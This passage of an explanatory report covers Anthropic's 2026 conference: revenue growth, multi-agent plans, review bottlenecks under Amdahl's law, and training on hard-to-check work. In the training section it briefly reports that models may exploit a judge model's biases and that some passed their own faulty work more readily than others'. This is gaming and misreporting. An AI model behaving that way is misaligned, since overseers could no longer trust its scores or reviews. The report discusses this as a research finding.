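Revenue grew less than the run rate in the first quarter because the quarter's total includes January, when sales were much lower. Some of the increase therefore appeared in second-quarter revenue. If sales had stayed at April's pace of $30 billion a year, or $7.5 billion a quarter, second-quarter revenue would have been 59% higher than first-quarter revenue. Sales kept rising, and the run rate passed $47 billion in late May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Comparing Amodei's figure of 80 with the second quarter's figure of 35 would wrongly suggest that growth had more than halved by the summer.

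Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, well below the roughly 78% a quarter needed to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue was still up about 12-fold from the same quarter of 2025, because that comparison includes the two very fast quarters before it. Year-over-year growth therefore slightly exceeded Amodei's "mere 10x", while the third-quarter rate, if sustained for a year, would produce about half of it.

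Anthropic's original plan may prove about right for 2026 as a whole. Third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $68 billion, seven and a half times the run rate at the end of 2025. If growth fell to 20% a quarter, the run rate would still reach about $90 billion by the end of December, ten times its level at the start of the year. Anthropic had difficulty because so much of the growth came in the first few months, before it had enough chips.

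Dario Amodei told Chang that planning for 80-fold growth would not have been rational. A company that buys computing capacity for 80-fold growth and gets tenfold growth has eight times the capacity it needs. He also correctly predicted that growth would not continue at that pace.

The reason growth slowed when it did is less clear. Anthropic was still buying extra capacity at high prices in the third quarter, so demand had not run out. Jung In Yun, an investor quoted by Business Standard, expected competition to push prices down further, in which case usage could grow faster than revenue.

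Anthropic's existing customers may also have limited room to increase their spending. Financial Express reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. If the measure covers all customers, those from a year earlier accounted for most of Anthropic's revenue. A company that went from $1 million a year to $9 million would have to spend $81 million to repeat that growth, and some large customers had already used up their token budgets in the spring.

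Digitec calculated that steady growth of 47% a quarter would bring in about $200 billion over the next four quarters, but expected growth to keep slowing. Anthropic owed about $70 billion for computing and infrastructure over the same period. Shetti and Basil reported in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* (Reuters) that Anthropic also warned investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing. If those suppliers lost that financing, Anthropic could get its capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

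### From one person's agent to a whole organization

Vora asked Dario Amodei which upcoming ability he was most excited about for the next six months. According to traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, a machine-generated account of the recording, he chose AI that works inside an organization. He said Claude Code had mostly made individuals more productive, and Anthropic now wanted groups of people and groups of Claudes to achieve more together than they could separately.

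Part of this was a move from single agents to hierarchies of agents. In daax-dev's version of the talk, *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), agents delegate work to other agents, some of which delegate it again. The feature launched that morning allowed only one level of delegation, so customers couldn't yet use it to build what Dario Amodei described. He has long used the phrase "a country of geniuses in the data center" for where AI is heading, and said Anthropic was starting with something more like a team of smart people in a room.

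Moving from individuals to organizations is a separate problem. Suppose a shop changes its refund policy. An engineer's agent can update the payment software, but the support team also needs new instructions, the accountants need a new report, and a lawyer has to approve the wording. Even if each employee has an excellent agent, they may still lose a week waiting for one another. An agent that worked for all of them could pass on each change as it happened, but it would need access to several departments' records, and someone would have to decide what it could share with whom.

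Dario Amodei also returned to a prediction from the 2025 conference that the first billion-dollar company with only one employee would appear in 2026. He said this "hasn't quite happened yet", but that two-person companies, which he did not name, had reached that value and seven months of the year remained.

### Amdahl's law

Anthropic's engineers had already run into the limits of faster coding. Dario Amodei said that 2026 was the first year Claude had sharply increased the number of internal pull requests at the company. He said that an organization that can write three or four times as many pull requests is soon limited by other things, and he explained this with Amdahl's law.

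The computer scientist Gene Amdahl formulated the law in 1967 for computers that split a calculation among several processors. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, 30 of them for coding, and an agent makes the coding four times faster. Coding now takes 7.5 hours and everything else still takes 70, so the whole project takes 77.5 hours, only about 1.3 times faster than before. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would still take 70 hours, which is about 1.4 times faster.

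| Change | Coding | Review | Other work | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 hours | 20 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours | 1.0 |
| Coding four times faster | 7.5 hours | 20 hours | 50 hours | 77.5 hours | 1.3 |
| Instant coding | 0 hours | 20 hours | 50 hours | 70 hours | 1.4 |
| Coding four times faster, review twice as fast | 7.5 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 67.5 hours | 1.5 |

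Once coding is four times faster, halving the review time saves more than eliminating the rest of the coding time. Amodei said security, verification, code review and design quality now needed to speed up.

The calculation assumes that the other work stays the same, but it may shrink or grow. A working prototype can replace a long design meeting, while a team that writes more code also has more to review. If reviewers can check 25 pull requests a week and their colleagues' output rises from 20 to 80, the backlog grows by 55 every week. The team then has to review less carefully, let the work wait or find another way to check it.

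Faster work also creates technical debt, the shortcuts and inconsistencies that make software harder to change later. Amodei said that Anthropic was in some cases releasing products two to five times faster and building up this debt at an extraordinary rate. The company then had to ask whether Claude could help reduce the debt, or at least keep track of it.

### Did review become the bottleneck?

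In a separate interview on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei described a job that Claude finished in five minutes and a person then took a few days to check. If checking took three eight-hour days, making Claude twice as fast would have saved two and a half minutes out of about 24 hours.

Developments at software companies after the conference mostly fit his argument. Sumner had moved from writing Bun to deciding which of robobun's changes to accept, and Spotify called its account of working with agents *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, according to Financial Express, so there was little human coding left to speed up. Shetti and Basil report that the company was considering more human oversight of some research and development decisions as its models took on more of the work, which would give people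 more to check.

None of these accounts gives the hours spent on coding and review before and after, so they don't show how large the bottleneck is. The Claude Code team avoided part of it by relying more on automated review for less critical code. That saves people's time only if the automated reviewer misses few serious faults, or if the faults it misses are easy to fix. A company could test this by recording how long each change waits for approval and how often it later has to undo one.

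### Training on work that tests cannot check

Amodei thought better models could remove some of the bottleneck, but the missing abilities are harder to train than coding. Coding has improved quickly because a program can check much of the result. During training, the model attempts a task, a computer runs the tests, and successful approaches become more likely. This can happen an enormous number of times without anyone reading the code.

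Tests help less with security, because they can show that a known attack fails but not that every attack will. They help even less with design, where two versions of a payment page may both work while one confuses half the customers. Amodei said Anthropic was now working on training for such tasks, and expected the same methods to improve Claude's writing and scientific research.

He did not explain how Anthropic would score the answers. People can judge them, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Another model can judge them quickly, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's biases. For example, a judge that favors long explanations would score a long review that misses the bug above a short one that finds it. In the self-grading research discussed earlier, some models passed their own faulty work more readily than another model's. A rubric can make the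 scoring more consistent, but someone still has to know what good work looks like.

Some hard-to-check work can be made easier to check. A company could require a model reviewing code to write a test that triggers any bug it reports, just as robobun has to reproduce a fault before it can submit a fix. This works for bugs, but the company can't use such a test to find out whether customers needed the feature.

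### Developers as the most important users

Daniela Amodei told the audience that developers "are the most important users of Claude", InfoQ reported. Anthropic employs many developers and has built mainly for them and for businesses from the start. She also valued their honesty, because companies easily get usage numbers but rarely get such candid criticism.

According to traeai, Claude Code began with this group. Anthropic had not planned to make a programming product, but it noticed that its models could write decent code and many of its heaviest users were developers. Dario Amodei said that Claude Code would not have worked in 2022 because the models were too weak. Like Penn that morning, he advised developers to keep revisiting ideas that seem impossible, since the answer can change within a few months.

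Daniela Amodei praised developers' candid feedback, but Anthropic had not always acted on their criticism that spring. In late April, the company admitted that three bugs had made Claude Code worse from 4 March and that its internal tests had missed them. Users had been correctly reporting the problems for weeks by then. When they first complained, Anthropic said it couldn't reproduce the problems and made no effort to fix them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

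Dario Amodei also said developers deserve attention because they adopt new technology fastest, which makes their experience "a foreshadowing of how things are going to work across the economy". His explanation for Claude's progress in coding, that tests can check code, is a reason to doubt this. If that explanation is right, Claude may improve more slowly at law, teaching and management, however eager people in those jobs are to use AI. Developers' experience is probably a better guide to work with quick, clear results, such as reconciling accounts, than to work whose quality takes years to judge.

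### "Hold light and shade"

Daniela Amodei said one of Anthropic's internal principles is to "hold light and shade", which means keeping both the promise and the risks of AI in mind. Her examples of the promise included a medical advice tool for places where the nearest doctor is dozens of miles away on dirt roads, and a developer who used Claude to monitor tomatoes. The risks she mentioned included job losses and the release of unsafe models.

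Daniela Amodei gave Mythos as an example of a model that could do a great deal for customers but also posed risks. She said its hacking ability had led Anthropic to be "slightly more cautious" and restrict access to selected organizations.

A principle this broad could justify almost any decision, so it matters most when following it requires a sacrifice. Amodei told Chang that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially, which is evidence that the company took the risk seriously. But Anthropic was also too short of chips to serve its existing customers properly, and Mythos was expensive to run. It may not have been able to fulfill some of the sales it gave up.

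The restriction on this class of model was also brief, since Fable 5 came out, with safeguards, only two months after the Mythos announcement. The delay gave the organizations in Project Glasswing time to repair some of their software before models this capable became widely available. Such a delay does much less to reduce the risk to jobs, since employers can replace workers just as easily two months later.

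### What had become a product by December

Teams of agents were the furthest along. Developers could use multiagent orchestration on the day of the talk, and by November a lead agent could write a program to run far more agents than it could direct on its own. These features were still in beta.

The plan for organizations had produced Claude Tag. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reported that by July Claude Tag was handling most of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests. This met Amodei's six-month timetable for at least one team, but that team builds Claude Code and is unusually good at working with it. Individual subscribers got the new projects in Claude Code before companies did.

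At the time of the talk, customers could already buy some help with checking, such as Code Review and the grader in Outcomes. Training the models on design and security judgment would show up as better results from those tools rather than as a separate product. To check whether the training has worked, a company can keep a set of old code changes in which its own staff later found faults, and count how many of those faults each new model catches.
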